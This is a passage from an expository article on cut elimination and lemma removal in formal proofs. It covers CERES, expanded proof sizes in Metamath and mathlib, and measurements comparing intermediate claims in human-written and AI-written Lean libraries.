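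$$P(a) \vee Q(b), \qquad \neg P(\alpha), \qquad \neg Q(\alpha)$$

The first clause comes from the lemma's proof and implies the lemma. The other two come from the argument that uses the lemma. In these, α stands for any object, so together they contradict the lemma. The clauses CERES collects are always jointly contradictory, whatever the original proof.

A resolution prover then searches for the contradiction. Here ¬P(a) and the first clause give Q(b), which contradicts ¬Q(b). Finally, CERES replaces each clause in this refutation with a piece of the original proof, leaving out the inferences that built the lemma. The result is a proof of the original conclusion whose only cuts are on the atomic statements P(a) and Q(b). It also identifies b as the object with property Q, which the version with the lemma does not do directly.

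CERES can do much less work than Gentzen's procedure because it analyzes the whole proof at once. Suppose a proof establishes A ∧ D but then uses only A, and removing the lemmas behind D takes an enormous number of steps. Gentzen's procedure starts with the uppermost cuts, so it eliminates every cut in the proof of D before discarding it. CERES has both A and ¬A among its clauses, and can stop once it derives a contradiction from those two. The speedup on proofs like this is non-elementary, and Leitsch reports that no method built from Gentzen's steps can have a non-elementary advantage over CERES.

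### Infinitely many primes

Baaz, Hetzl and colleagues (2008), in *CERES*, applied the method to Fürstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes. In their version, a set of natural numbers is open if, for each member x, it contains a whole progression x, x + d, x + 2d, … for some positive d. A set is closed if its complement is open. The argument runs as follows:

1. The multiples of a prime p form a closed set, because the numbers that leave a remainder on division by p form an open one.
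2. If there were only finitely many primes, the union of their sets of multiples would also be closed.
3. Every number except 1 has a prime divisor, so the complement of that union is {1}, which must be open.
4. But every nonempty open set is infinite, and {1} is not.

The lemmas to be removed were that the multiples of the primes cover everything except 1, that their union is closed, that {1} is open, and that nonempty open sets are infinite. Removing only the topological vocabulary is easier. Idris Mercer did this in 2009 by restating the proof in plain set theory, without any formal procedure, according to *there are many primes* (2015).

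CERES then handled only first-order proofs without induction, so people had to prepare the proof for it. Baaz and colleagues treated sets as a second kind of object and wrote a template of about 1,360 lines for an infinite sequence of proofs, each showing that a list of primes p₀, …, pᵣ is incomplete. The need for such templates later prompted *CERES for First-Order Schemata* (2013), which extends the method to handle them directly. Baaz and colleagues also assumed three facts that would normally need induction: every positive number has a predecessor, division leaves a remainder, and every number except 1 has a prime divisor. Because these facts are assumptions of the final theorem, cut elimination does not remove them. The last is a lemma in the usual version of Euclid's proof, so the output avoids lemmas only because people had made some of them assumptions of the theorem.

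The software extracted the clauses automatically, producing 1,041 for a list of 13 primes, or 97 after redundant ones were removed. But the theorem prover Prover9 could refute the clauses only for a list of one prime, which shows only that there is more than one prime. Baaz and colleagues constructed the other refutations by hand, using Euclid's proof as a guide.

Two clauses do most of the work. By the first, which expresses the false assumption, one of p₀, …, pᵣ divides every number greater than 1. By the second, no number is both a multiple of m and one more than a multiple of m, if m is greater than 1. The topological proof had used a general form of this fact to show that the union was closed. Now consider a number p₀ · j + 1. It is not divisible by p₀, so one of the other primes must divide it. Choosing j to be a multiple of p₁ rules out p₁ as well. Continuing through the list leads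 to

$$p_0 \cdot p_1 \cdots p_r + 1,$$

which none of the primes divides. This is Euclid's argument.

The same clauses also yield a different argument. If p₀ and p₁ are the only primes, then p₁ must divide p₀ + 1 and p₀ must divide p₁ + 1. Only the primes 2 and 3 satisfy both conditions, and neither divides 5. This argument produces particular numbers rather than extending any given list of primes, as Euclid's does. Baaz and colleagues therefore describe the clauses as a "reservoir" of elementary proofs.

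Ten years later a computer eliminated the cuts without human guidance. Ebner (2018), in *Fast Cut-Elimination using Proof Terms*, used a compact representation of proofs that made one artificial example run a million times faster than with a Gentzen-style procedure. On a formalization close to the earlier one, Ebner expected Euclid's number but got a prime divisor of

$$2 \cdot p_0 \cdot p_1 \cdots p_n + 1.$$

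For the primes 2, 3 and 5, this is 61 instead of Euclid's 31. The extra factor of 2 seems to depend on how the formalization proves that nonempty open sets are infinite. A slightly different proof of that fact gives a factor of 3 and the number 91, which is 7 × 13.

This small difference matters for any plan to remove human ideas from a library. The lemma about open sets is gone, but the result still shows an arbitrary choice that someone made while proving it. A prover can avoid such traces by discarding the human proof and searching for a cut-free one from scratch, which keeps only the human theorem. Ebner included this option for comparison and found it surprisingly fast on small examples.

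### One proof with many cut-free forms

Cut elimination requires choosing which cut to reduce next, and often how to reduce it. For example, one proof of A ∧ A from A ∨ A uses the lemma A. The proof of the lemma considers two cases, and the rest of the argument uses the lemma twice. Copying the rest of the argument into each case gives a proof that splits into cases once and derives A ∧ A in both. Copying the lemma's proof instead gives a proof that derives the two halves of A ∧ A separately, splitting into cases each time. Hetzl (2015), in *Herbrand-confluence in the classical sequent calculus*, points out that even this small proof has infinitely many cut-free forms.

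Those forms differ only in arrangement, but Baaz and Hetzl (2011), in *On the Non-Confluence of Cut-Elimination*, proved that cut-free forms of the same proof can differ by much more than that. They modified Pudlak's short proof that reaches 2ₙ so that each basic step could be carried out in more than one way. Cut elimination makes an enormous number of copies of that step, and the copies need not all be carried out the same way. The number of inferences in the original proof grows only polynomially with n, but the number of cut-free forms grows non-elementarily, and Hetzl gives it as 2ₙ.

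These forms use different instances of the assumptions and combine them differently. Baaz and Hetzl also excluded proofs with irrelevant parts, where the only choice would be which part to discard. They call their example extreme but expect a weaker version of the effect in ordinary mathematics, because the example's structure is realistic.

Cut elimination has fewer possible outcomes when the lemmas are simple. Hetzl and Strassburger (2013) proved in *Herbrand-Confluence* that, for a natural class of proofs, every way of eliminating cuts without discarding anything leads to the same instances. The class covers lemmas of the form "there is an x with A(x)", where A has no quantifiers, and a later result that Hetzl describes also allows "there is an x such that for all y". The prime-number proof is outside both classes, because the definition of "open" alone has the pattern "for every member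 there is a d such that every…". CERES allows more outcomes still, since it can reach cut-free proofs that no sequence of Gentzen's steps produces.

A library therefore has no single cut-free version. Anyone removing its lemmas would have to choose a procedure, and that choice could affect which mathematical arguments a learner sees.

### How people shaped the results

Both theorems already had elementary proofs, and the people removing the lemmas knew them. When a proof has many cut-free forms, someone steering the elimination may well arrive at a familiar one, so recovering van der Waerden's and Euclid's arguments is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ebner's result is more convincing because the elimination was automated and still produced a proof very close to Euclid's.

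The two cases do show that these theorems do not need topological lemmas. Euclid's argument is short, so the topology did not save much length there either. Neither case tests whether theorems with no known elementary proof need such lemmas. Girard eliminated only the cuts that kept the proof from being combinatorial, so his analysis is better evidence that one set of lemmas can replace another than that a prover can do without any.

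People also had to interpret the output. Leitsch notes that cut-free proofs are often too large to read and understand directly, so logicians extract the list of instances and interpret that instead. CERES did run automatically on two simpler proofs, one about an infinite tape of symbols and one about lattices (a kind of ordered structure). In the tape example, different refutations again gave different mathematical arguments, but people had to recognise that they were different.

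The same proof can be formalized in many ways, and Leitsch warns that unnecessary cuts can make the clauses too complex for a prover to refute. The logicians in these studies wrote their formal proofs with elimination in mind, unlike mathlib's contributors, who wrote theirs for other people to build on.

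## Measurements: expanding whole libraries down to primitives

Nobody appears to have eliminated the cuts from an entire library. Inlining is much easier to study, because counts of how often each entry cites the others are enough to calculate the size of the inlined library without writing it out.

### Two plus two equals four

Metamath is a proof checker whose only basic operation is to substitute expressions for variables. Its main database contains more than 26,000 proofs that start from the axioms of logic and set theory, including a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

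In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, a thread on the Metamath mailing list, Anarcocap-socdem (2024) reported that this proof and those of the 619 earlier theorems it relies on have 12,178 steps in total. Expanding every citation back to the axioms would take 5,887,862,241,803 steps (about 5.9 × 10¹²). Anarcocap-socdem guessed that only the larger number included the construction of the complex numbers from set theory. Mario Carneiro, a long-time Metamath contributor, replied that both counts start from the basic properties of complex numbers as axioms, and that they differ only in whether a reused proof is counted once or every time it is used.

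The code in Debian's *mmcmds.c* computes both numbers. For the smaller, it counts the steps in each theorem's proof once, however many other proofs cite the theorem. For the larger, it counts an axiom as one step and a theorem as the sum of the sizes of everything its proof cites, added again for each citation. It then subtracts one for each hypothesis of a cited theorem, because the citing proof has already supplied that step. Suppose a theorem T has one hypothesis and a proof with three steps, which are the hypothesis, an axiom and a rule that combines them. A proof that establishes the hypothesis with one axiom and then cites T has an expanded size of 1 + (3 − 1) = 3.

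A computer would need about 98 minutes to write out the expanded proof of 2 + 2 = 4 at a billion steps a second, and Carneiro warned that the individual steps could also become very long. A full tree would be larger still, because the program does not count repeats when a proof is in Metamath's compressed format, which stores each piece repeated within a proof only once.

The project's home page gives figures that also include the proofs of the complex-number properties:

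| | Complex-number properties assumed | Complex-number properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier theorems used | 619 | 2,913 |
| Longest chain of citations | 84 | 184 |
| Steps, counting each theorem's proof once | 12,178 | 26,323 |
| Steps after expanding every citation | about 5.9 × 10¹² | about 7.4 × 10²⁸ |

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of the database. The command behind the home page's figures also skips steps that only check that an expression is well formed, while the 2024 command did not. Even so, proving the complex-number properties roughly doubles the stored proof and multiplies the expanded one by about 10¹⁶, so the computer that needed 98 minutes would now need more than two trillion years.

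Most of this work goes into constructing the number 2, which in Metamath's database is the complex number 2 + 0i. The construction formalizes about 70 pages of one textbook and nearly all of another. Anarcocap-socdem (2021), in *Is there a proof for "2+2=4" without passing through the reals?*, asked for a more direct proof. Norman Megill, Metamath's founder, pointed to a version for the ordinals, a simpler kind of number in set theory. That proof still takes about 14,000 steps before expansion, partly because the database defines addition for finite and infinite ordinals together. Megill thought many steps could be much shorter if this theorem were the only goal.

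The same fact needs only three equations from the Peano axioms, with S for "plus one": 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), 2 + 1 = S(2 + 0) and 2 + 0 = 2. The figure of 7.4 × 10²⁸ comes from expanding one particular proof in a library built for more general purposes, and is therefore not a lower bound on the length of a proof without lemmas.

### The same calculation for mathlib

In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for all of mathlib, using a version from October 2025. They built a graph of 463,719 entries, including definitions and theorems, and recorded how many times each entry refers to each of the others. About 60 pairs of entries referred to each other, which would have made the expansion endless, so they merged each pair, leaving 463,661 entries.

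The expansion stops at Lean's core library, which supplies basic notions such as "and" and the natural numbers. Everything there counts as a primitive of length 1. If an entry u mentions the entries v₁, …, vₖ, and mentions vᵢ a total of wᵢ times, its unwrapped length is

$$|u| = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,|v_i|$$

The entries `swap` and `swap_back`, which swap the two halves of an "and" once and twice, show how this works. Add a third entry that swaps four times:

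```lean
theorem swap_four (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : P ∧ Q :=
  swap_back P Q (swap_back P Q h)
```

The statement of `swap` contains `Prop` twice and `And` twice. Its proof term repeats the types of the inputs, which adds two uses of `Prop` and one of `And`, and uses `And.intro`, `And.right` and `And.left` once each. That makes 10 primitives. Each of the other two entries has the same 7 primitives in its statement and inputs, followed by two references to the previous entry.

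| Entry | Depth | Calculation | Unwrapped length |
|---|---|---|---|
| `swap` | 1 | 4 + 3 + 3 | 10 |
| `swap_back` | 2 | 7 + 2 × 10 | 27 |
| `swap_four` | 3 | 7 + 2 × 27 | 61 |

Depth is the length of the longest chain of references from an entry down to a primitive. The three entries have Lean source code of about the same length, but their unwrapped length more than doubles at each level.

Aksenov and colleagues found much the same pattern throughout mathlib. The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level, and the deepest entries are about 300 levels from the primitives. The longest entry, a result about maps between schemes (the spaces studied in algebraic geometry), unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives (roughly 2³⁴⁵).

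Deeper entries are not much longer to write. Aksenov and colleagues measured wrapped length in tokens, the words and symbols of the source code, and found that the median stays between about 50 and 120 at nearly every depth. They chose tokens over references because a single tactic can generate many references to basic facts. Unwrapped length tends to grow with wrapped length, doubling for every two or three additional tokens (about 0.4 bits per token).

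Some very short entries are exceptions. The entry stating that zero is infinitesimal, in a number system that includes infinitely small numbers, has 8 tokens but an unwrapped length of 3.6 × 10³¹. The fact is trivial, and nearly all of the length comes from defining the number system. A huge unwrapped length therefore does not indicate that a theorem is difficult or that its proof needed a clever lemma.

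The growth rate per level also depends on what counts as a level. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a depth of 84 in a February 2026 version of Mathlib. Their graph had 308,129 entries, a third fewer than the other graph, so the two teams probably counted entries differently. Splitting one entry into two can lengthen a chain of references without changing the expanded proof. An expansion to 10¹⁰⁴ over 84 levels would mean growth of about four bits per level instead of one.

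### What the expanded sizes include

An unwrapped length of 10¹⁰⁴ is the size of a tree, which counts every copy of a lemma separately. The copies of an inlined mathlib lemma are almost all identical, so a DAG, which stores each duplicate once, could hold the inlined library in about the same space as the original, as with the doubling example. Even single proofs contain a lot of repetition. In a 2019 discussion in the Lean community's chat archive, the proof that multiplying a rational number by 1 leaves it unchanged had size 2,256 as a tree but 633 as a DAG. A DAG would help less with Metamath's expanded proofs, because each citation of a theorem can substitute different expressions into it.

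Much of the length also comes from statements and types rather than from lemmas. They account for 49 of the 61 primitives in `swap_four`. The other 12 are inference steps, three for each of the four copies of `swap`. In mathlib, the formula also expands definitions, so the statement of a theorem about schemes has an enormous unwrapped length even without its proof.

The references are mixed. Li and colleagues found that 43.9% of the dependencies in mathlib arise only from proofs, 8.1% only from statements, and nearly half from both. Lean itself inserts 74.2% of the dependencies, which do not appear in the source code. When an author writes a + 0 = a, for example, Lean adds references that specify which addition and which zero the author means. The second most cited entry in the library, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself. People did not choose to cite it that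 often as a useful lemma. The published totals do not show how much of the 10¹⁰⁴ would remain if only lemmas were expanded.

The totals also depend on where the expansion stops. A theorem from Lean's core library counts as a single primitive, however long its proof is, so some human lemmas remain. Expanding the core theorems too would increase the totals, perhaps by a lot, since proving the complex-number properties in Metamath multiplied the expanded size by 10¹⁶.

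Neither calculation includes cut elimination. Simplifying `swap_four` removes all four swaps and leaves `And.intro h.1 h.2`. With its statement, this has 10 primitives instead of 61. Other proofs could become much longer, so the unwrapped length of an entry is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the size of its cut-free proof. The Metamath expansion is somewhat closer to cut elimination because it repeats a theorem's proof for each particular case, but it keeps every use of modus ponens and the accompanying intermediate statements. Aryal measures the effect of simplification directly by comparing Lean proofs with their cut-free forms.

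### Is human mathematics the compressible part?

Aksenov and colleagues argue from their measurements that human mathematics, the mathematics people discover and value, is a small and unusually compressible part of formal mathematics, which they define as everything that follows from the axioms. On this view, people work in areas where a few well-chosen definitions and lemmas make very long arguments short.

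Formal mathematics as a whole certainly contains a vast amount that nobody would want. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, which starts with some true statements, joins every pair with "and", then joins every pair of the results, and so on. Starting from ten statements, the first round produces about 100, the second 10,000, the third 100 million, and the tenth about 10¹⁰²⁴. The results are easy to prove but pointless.

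Other statements may have no short proofs at all. Aksenov and colleagues consider propositional formulas that no assignment of "true" and "false" can make true. They argue that proving this about a typical large formula means, in effect, checking every assignment, and that no system of definitions can avoid the work. They say a general shortcut would contradict the assumption P ≠ NP, which is roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. But short proofs for every such formula would imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists also doubt but nobody has shown to conflict with P ≠ NP. Even assuming NP ≠ coNP would show only that some formulas lack short proofs, not that typical ones do. The claim is plausible, but it needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

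To explain why human mathematics compresses so well, Aksenov and colleagues compare proofs to strings of symbols, in which a definition or lemma is a name for a longer string. In one model, the order of the symbols does not matter, so with only one symbol, a string is a number written in tally marks. If 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 each get a name, any number below a million takes at most 54 symbols, nine for each digit. Naming the next power of ten extends the range tenfold and adds only nine symbols to the longest expression.

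When order matters, the same method works much less well. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 letters using only a and b, far too many for a modest number of names to shorten them all. Aksenov and colleagues proved that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, names can shorten the hardest strings by at most a constant factor. Shortening them further takes exponentially many names.

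They then compared several versions of these models with mathlib. In the table, "bits" means the logarithm of unwrapped length.

| | Bits against depth | Wrapped length against depth | Bits against wrapped length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Straight line | Roughly flat | Straight line |
| Named powers of ten | Straight line | Flat | No relation |
| All numbers, written with those names | Straight line | Rising line | Straight line |
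| Ordered strings, few names | Almost no depth | Almost no depth | Logarithmic curve |
| Ordered strings, very many names | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Square-root curve |

The powers of ten match mathlib in the first two columns but not the third. Each power is ten copies of the previous one, so its wrapped length is always 10 and cannot depend on anything else. Using all numbers instead gives a match in the third column but loses the match in the second. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that mathlib is a mixture of the two, since its median wrapped length may rise slightly with depth. They reject the ordered strings because each version fails to match mathlib in at least two columns.

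The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The doubling example, in which each lemma uses its predecessor twice, also matches mathlib in the first two columns. Yet it contains no real mathematics, and a simple program could generate it. Doubling at each level shows only that entries reuse earlier ones. Carneiro made the same point about Metamath, where the growth rate depends on how densely the paths through the library converge.

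Ordered strings can produce the same curves too. Suppose the first name stands for ab, the second for two copies of the first, the third for two copies of the second, and so on. Order matters in these strings, yet each name has a two-symbol definition and stands for a string twice as long as the last. Aksenov and colleagues exclude ordered strings with few names by assuming that names are scattered among the strings more or less at random. One name would then almost never help to define another, but mathematicians do not choose lemmas at random. The graph also records only how many times an entry mentions each of the others, not the order of the mentions, so it could not show whether order matters.

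A stronger test would need something to compare mathlib with. People could only have written mathlib if it was compressible, because nobody can type an entry with 10¹⁰⁴ parts. The fact that it compresses well therefore does not show that human mathematics compresses better than mathematics a machine might develop by itself, which would also have to fit in a computer.

Aksenov and colleagues hope that compression could eventually guide an AI system towards interesting mathematics, which might replace some human taste with a calculation. They suggest scoring each entry by the ratio of its unwrapped to its wrapped length. By that measure alone, the fact that zero is infinitesimal would score more than 10³⁰. They propose a refinement, similar to Google's PageRank, that scores entries more highly when other valuable entries depend on them.

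They also say they do not know which of mathlib's names account for the compression. Many entries are abbreviations or special cases that contribute little, whereas the general notion of a filter lets mathlib treat many kinds of limit at once. Keeping only the names of entries that define types or properties gave little compression, which suggests that much of it comes from the other entries. These include functions and constructions as well as lemmas.

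Unwrapped length cannot show whether humans chose good lemmas, because it does not depend on which intermediate results have names. If someone deletes a lemma and copies its proof into every entry that cites it, the written entries get longer but their unwrapped lengths stay the same. A better test would be to choose a fixed number of names that make the library as short as possible, then compare them with the names mathlib's contributors chose. Aksenov and colleagues propose this optimization but leave it open.

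## Measurements: removing intermediate claims inside single proofs

When Aksenov and colleagues expanded mathlib down to primitives, the only lemmas they kept were the intermediate claims that authors usually prove with `have`. In October 2026, Aryal removed such claims from inside each proof but kept every citation of a library lemma as a single step, so Aryal's proofs are cut-free only if those citations don't count as cuts.

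### The proofs and the method

Aryal measured about 143,000 proofs from mathlib and 26,000 from OpenAI's AI-written library. The OpenAI proofs come from 96 projects, about as many as Aryal's laptop could compile, chosen at random out of 524. Three smaller AI-written sets come from other systems: results on sphere packing by Math Inc's Gauss, solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates by AxiomProver, and solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by Aristotle. Aryal also included two human research formalizations, of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and of sphere eversion (turning a sphere inside out), because their purpose is closer to that of the AI projects, which aim at particular results. Aryal left out proofs with fewer than 10 steps.

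Aryal defines a cut as a `have`, a `let` that names a proof, or a function applied directly to a proof, like the detour left after inlining `swap`. The work needed to remove a cut depends on how often the rest of the proof uses the claim. If the claim is never used, the cut is dead and the program deletes the claim's proof. If it is used once, the cut is linear and the program moves the proof to where it is needed. Only a shared cut, whose claim is used more than once, requires copying. An early version of the program overstated how often proofs reuse their claims because it also counted mentions inside types, which never require a copy. Aryal fixed this before reporting any results.

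Some cut-free forms are far too large to write out, so Aryal computed their sizes using hash-consing. The program builds the proof's DAG and records at each node the size its subproof would have if written out as a full tree. This is one plus the tree sizes of the subproofs the step uses. The doubling example with n = 300 would need only about 300 additions.

### Compression, compressibility and redundancy

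Aryal compares three sizes for each proof: the size as written, the size of the cut-free form, and the size of the best layout, which keeps those of the author's claims that save space and removes the rest. A claim with u uses and a proof of size |p| saves u − 1 copies of that proof, but costs one node for each use and one for the `have`. It stays in the best layout exactly when

$$(u-1)\,|p| > u+1.$$

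A claim with two uses thus needs a proof of at least four nodes to be worth stating, as far as size goes. The three measures, all in bits, are

$$\kappa = \log_2 \frac{\text{cut-free}}{\text{written}}, \qquad \chi = \log_2 \frac{\text{cut-free}}{\text{best}}, \qquad \rho = \log_2 \frac{\text{written}}{\text{best}}.$$

Cut compression, κ, measures how much the author's intermediate claims shorten a proof. Compressibility, χ, measures how much they could shorten it if the author dropped the ones that make it longer, and redundancy, ρ, measures how much those claims lengthen it, so κ = χ − ρ. A proof with κ = 1 is half the size of its cut-free form, and a proof with negative κ would be shorter without its intermediate claims.

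Here is a small example with one useful claim and one wasteful one:

```lean
theorem four (A B C D : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C)
    (k : C → D) : (D ∧ D) ∧ (D ∧ D) :=
  have c : C := g (f a)
  have d : D := k c
  And.intro (And.intro d d) (And.intro d d)
```

We count one node for each name that the proof uses and one for each `have`, ignoring types. The last line has 7 nodes, the proof of `d` has 2, the proof of `c` has 3, and the two `have`s add 2, for a total of 14.

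| Version | Calculation | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 7 + 2 + 3 + 2 | 14 |
| Cut-free: four copies of `k (g (f a))` | 3 + 4 × 4 | 19 |
| Best layout: keep `d`, remove `c` | 7 + 4 + 1 | 12 |

So κ is log₂(19/14) ≈ 0.44 bits, χ is 0.66 and ρ is 0.22. The claim `d` saves more nodes than it adds because the last line uses it four times. The claim `c` is used only once and adds two nodes. The ratio 19/14 also means that cut elimination makes, on average, about 1.36 copies of each node in the written proof.

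### Small savings and a few enormous ones

| Library | Proofs | With a cut | Larger with their cuts | Dead cuts | Linear cuts | Shared cuts | Mean compressibility (bits) | Mean redundancy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 143,448 | 17% | 13% | 1% | 74% | 25% | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Human research | 3,195 | 33% | 26% | 1% | 77% | 22% | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| OpenAI | 25,928 | 47% | 40% | 2% | 82% | 16% | 0.035 | 0.071 |
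| Sphere packing | 3,553 | 54% | 50% | 3% | 88% | 9% | 0.022 | 0.188 |
| Putnam | 353 | 73% | 67% | 4% | 86% | 10% | 0.056 | 0.174 |
| IMO | 29 | 69% | 55% | 2% | 86% | 12% | 0.056 | 0.159 |

Five out of six mathlib proofs contain no cut. Of the cuts in the remaining proofs, 74% are linear and save nothing, so people presumably write them to organize an argument or to help Lean. Subtracting mathlib's redundancy from its compressibility leaves 0.014 bits, so removing every intermediate claim enlarges a mathlib proof by a geometric average of about 1%. The same calculation for OpenAI's library gives −0.036 bits, so its proofs would shrink by about 2.5%. Even if a proof could store every repeated subproof once with no overhead, sharing would halve the size of only 2.1% of mathlib's proofs.

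A few mathlib proofs consist of hundreds of nested claims, and their cut-free forms are between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times as large as the originals. If mathlib's average compressibility includes these proofs, there can be at most about 14 of them, since 14 would account for all the bits in the total. They also make any ratio of summed sizes useless, which is why Aryal averages bits per proof. Aryal does report that mathlib's proofs are 36% smaller in total than their cut-free forms, but that total must exclude these proofs, since a single one would raise the figure to practically 100%.

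Aryal also measured how often mathlib's proofs meet the conditions for the towers of exponentials in the theorems. In a proof term, removing one cut can create another if the claim is an implication, because its proof is a function that the rest of the argument applies to something. Removing cuts without this structure makes a proof grow by at most a single exponential. About 21% of mathlib's cuts have this structure once definitions are unfolded, but removing cuts creates new ones in only 0.8% of proofs, so typical library proofs are very different from Boolos's example. Proofs that share such implications also have less compression available (0.50 to 0.59 bits) than proofs that share only simpler claims (0.74 bits). Aryal suggests that mathematicians use these implications for abstraction rather than to save space.

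Aryal then measured whole projects, treating each project's own lemmas as cuts and copying their proofs wherever the project cites them. Aryal counted mathlib as 1,193 projects. With inlining, the median project grows by a factor of about 2.1 (2^1.1) in mathlib and about 2.8 (2^1.5) in OpenAI's library. The two libraries seemed to differ with the first 67 OpenAI projects, but the difference was no longer statistically significant with 94.

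### How people and AI systems use lemmas

In OpenAI's library, 40% of proofs are larger with their cuts than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Most of this gap arises because AI-written proofs contain cuts more often, not because AI systems choose much worse intermediate claims than people do. Among proofs with at least one cut, roughly 85% in OpenAI's library and roughly three quarters in mathlib would be shorter without their cuts.

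Compressibility covers only claims that the proof's author wrote, so it misses repetition the author didn't notice. To find this repetition, Aryal eliminated every cut, searched the result for identical subproofs, and named each one where doing so would make the proof smaller. The realized share is the saving from the author's own claims, in their best layout, divided by the saving from this search.

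| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized share, all proofs | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% |
| Realized share, proofs without automation | 86% | 82% | 55% | 33% |

OpenAI's share is low because its proofs contain about three times as much repetition as mathlib's (0.115 bits against 0.039), even though its claims could save slightly more per proof (0.035 bits against 0.029). Much of the repetition comes from automated tactics such as `omega`, which settles questions about whole-number arithmetic by writing a long certificate into the proof term. Authors cannot name subproofs inside a certificate. OpenAI's proofs call automation 21% of the time and mathlib's 4%, so the second row of the table is the fairer comparison.

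People still do better in that row. But if one picks a project at random from each library and compares only proofs without automation, the OpenAI project realizes the larger share 36% of the time, so the two libraries overlap considerably. They overlap much less on redundancy, where the OpenAI project is more redundant 94% of the time. Mathlib misses savings too. Its proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8 × 8 matrix, has determinant 1 has 561,653 nodes, and naming the repeated subproofs would reduce it to 21,052.

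Aryal's method finds only identical subproofs. It misses savings that an author could have made by stating a general lemma and applying it to different cases, as in the proof of P(2ⁿ). The 73% and the 31% are therefore shares of the repetition this method can find, and nobody has measured the equivalent for general lemmas on this scale.

Several other differences between the libraries could explain part of the gap. Mathlib's reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them. The human research projects, which were less polished, fall between mathlib and OpenAI on most measures, though there are only 11 of them, from two efforts. Aryal also had to compile everything against one version of mathlib, and 20% of the sphere-packing theorems, 11% of the Putnam ones and 67% of the IMO ones failed to compile. Longer proofs fail more often, so those that compiled are unusually short. The comparison of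 cuts also does not control for subject matter.

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted claims in the source code of a different set of libraries and found a similar surplus. Mathlib and two other human-reviewed libraries have 0.21 to 0.64 intermediate claims per theorem, while four AI-written libraries have 0.81 to 3.22. The most direct comparison is between CSLib, a human-reviewed library of computer science with 0.31 claims per theorem, and CSLib Frontier, an AI-written extension on the same subject with 1.61.

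A separate archive of one-off proofs, also maintained by mathlib's contributors, has 0.89 claims per theorem, which is within the AI range. Evidently, people who prove a result for its own sake leave more facts inside the proof too. Purpose does not explain every difference, though, because the AI-written libraries mark 14% to 37% of their entries as private, so that no other file can use them, compared with 3.3% in the archive and at most about 4% in the human-reviewed libraries. Asher and Pellegrino also tried measures based on proof terms, like Aryal's, but set them aside because the results varied as much between areas of mathlib as between libraries.

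One likely cause is the way developers train AI provers. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-Refactor* that training rewards a prover when its proof compiles, but not for turning part of the proof into a reusable lemma. This fits with how easily AI-written proofs can be shortened. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu et al. (2026) trained a model that reduced their length by 87%, 57% and 50% on three sets of competition problems, although it could replace whole arguments as well as remove wasteful claims.

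Length is a poor guide to the quality of lemmas in any case. Fu and colleagues built a system that extracts general lemmas from finished proofs, and compared it with a standard refactoring tool on 12 Putnam proofs. Their system removed fewer words, 4.5% against 8.3%, but an AI judge rated its proofs higher, particularly for how the lemmas were stated. (In a separate check, the judge preferred the same version as human reviewers 75% of the time.)

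People and AI systems also differ in which existing lemmas they cite. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had three language models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in ordinary language. The models could cite Euclid's definitions, axioms and earlier propositions, but the prompt did not include his proofs. About 40% of Claude Opus 4.6's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Thomas Heath's English edition. For one proposition about ratios, Heath's text cites three earlier propositions, while the AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion. Telling another model, GPT-6 Astra, to prefer established propositions hardly changed what it cited.

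These percentages make the models look less dependent on Euclid's lemmas than they were. Heath's text often relies on a definition without citing it, whereas the models cite far more of everything. Opus made about 3,575 citations per run against Heath's 1,889, including roughly 2,150 citations of earlier propositions against Heath's 1,640. But the models tended to cite propositions from further back. Where an Opus proof took a different route from Euclid's, about half of its extra citations were to results that Euclid's proof relied on indirectly. The models had often rebuilt one of his lemmas from the results behind it instead of citing it, and Opus's proofs averaged 568 words to Heath's 314. This suggests that a prover can do without some human lemmas by writing modestly longer proofs, provided that it still has the earlier lemmas.

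### Why local and library-wide costs differ

The increase of 1% per proof is far smaller than the library-wide expansion, in which one mathlib entry grew to 10¹⁰⁴ primitives. This is partly because mathlib has far more library references than local claims. It contains 0.21 intermediate claims per theorem, whereas the network graph by Li and colleagues has 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 entries, or about 27 per entry. Excluding the three quarters that Lean inserts automatically leaves about seven per entry.

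Growth also compounds in a full expansion, because each entry contains the expansions of everything beneath it. Removing a claim inside a proof can enlarge only that proof, since anything that cites the theorem still counts it as one step. Aksenov and colleagues found that full expansion adds about one bit per level, which doubles the size each time, and mathlib has about 300 levels. Aryal found that inlining a project's own lemmas multiplies the size by 2^1.1. This would also compound if each project built on the last, so ten projects in a row would multiply the size by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

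Another difference is that Aryal's figures are averages and medians over proof steps, while 10¹⁰⁴ is the size of mathlib's largest entry, including its types and definitions. Aryal's extremes are similarly large, since 2⁴⁵⁰ is about 10¹³⁵. Neither expansion includes the other, so removing both the local claims and the library lemmas could produce proofs larger than either study reports.

Someone who wanted to strip human choices out of mathlib could therefore begin by removing the intermediate claims, which would make only a handful of proofs much larger. But this would achieve little, because after `c` is removed from the example above, the term `g (f a)` still proves C, and any program that infers types can recover the missing statement. Removing such statements for good would require inlining the library lemmas that the proof applies, which makes proofs grow far more.

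## Experiments: recovering lemmas from expanded proofs

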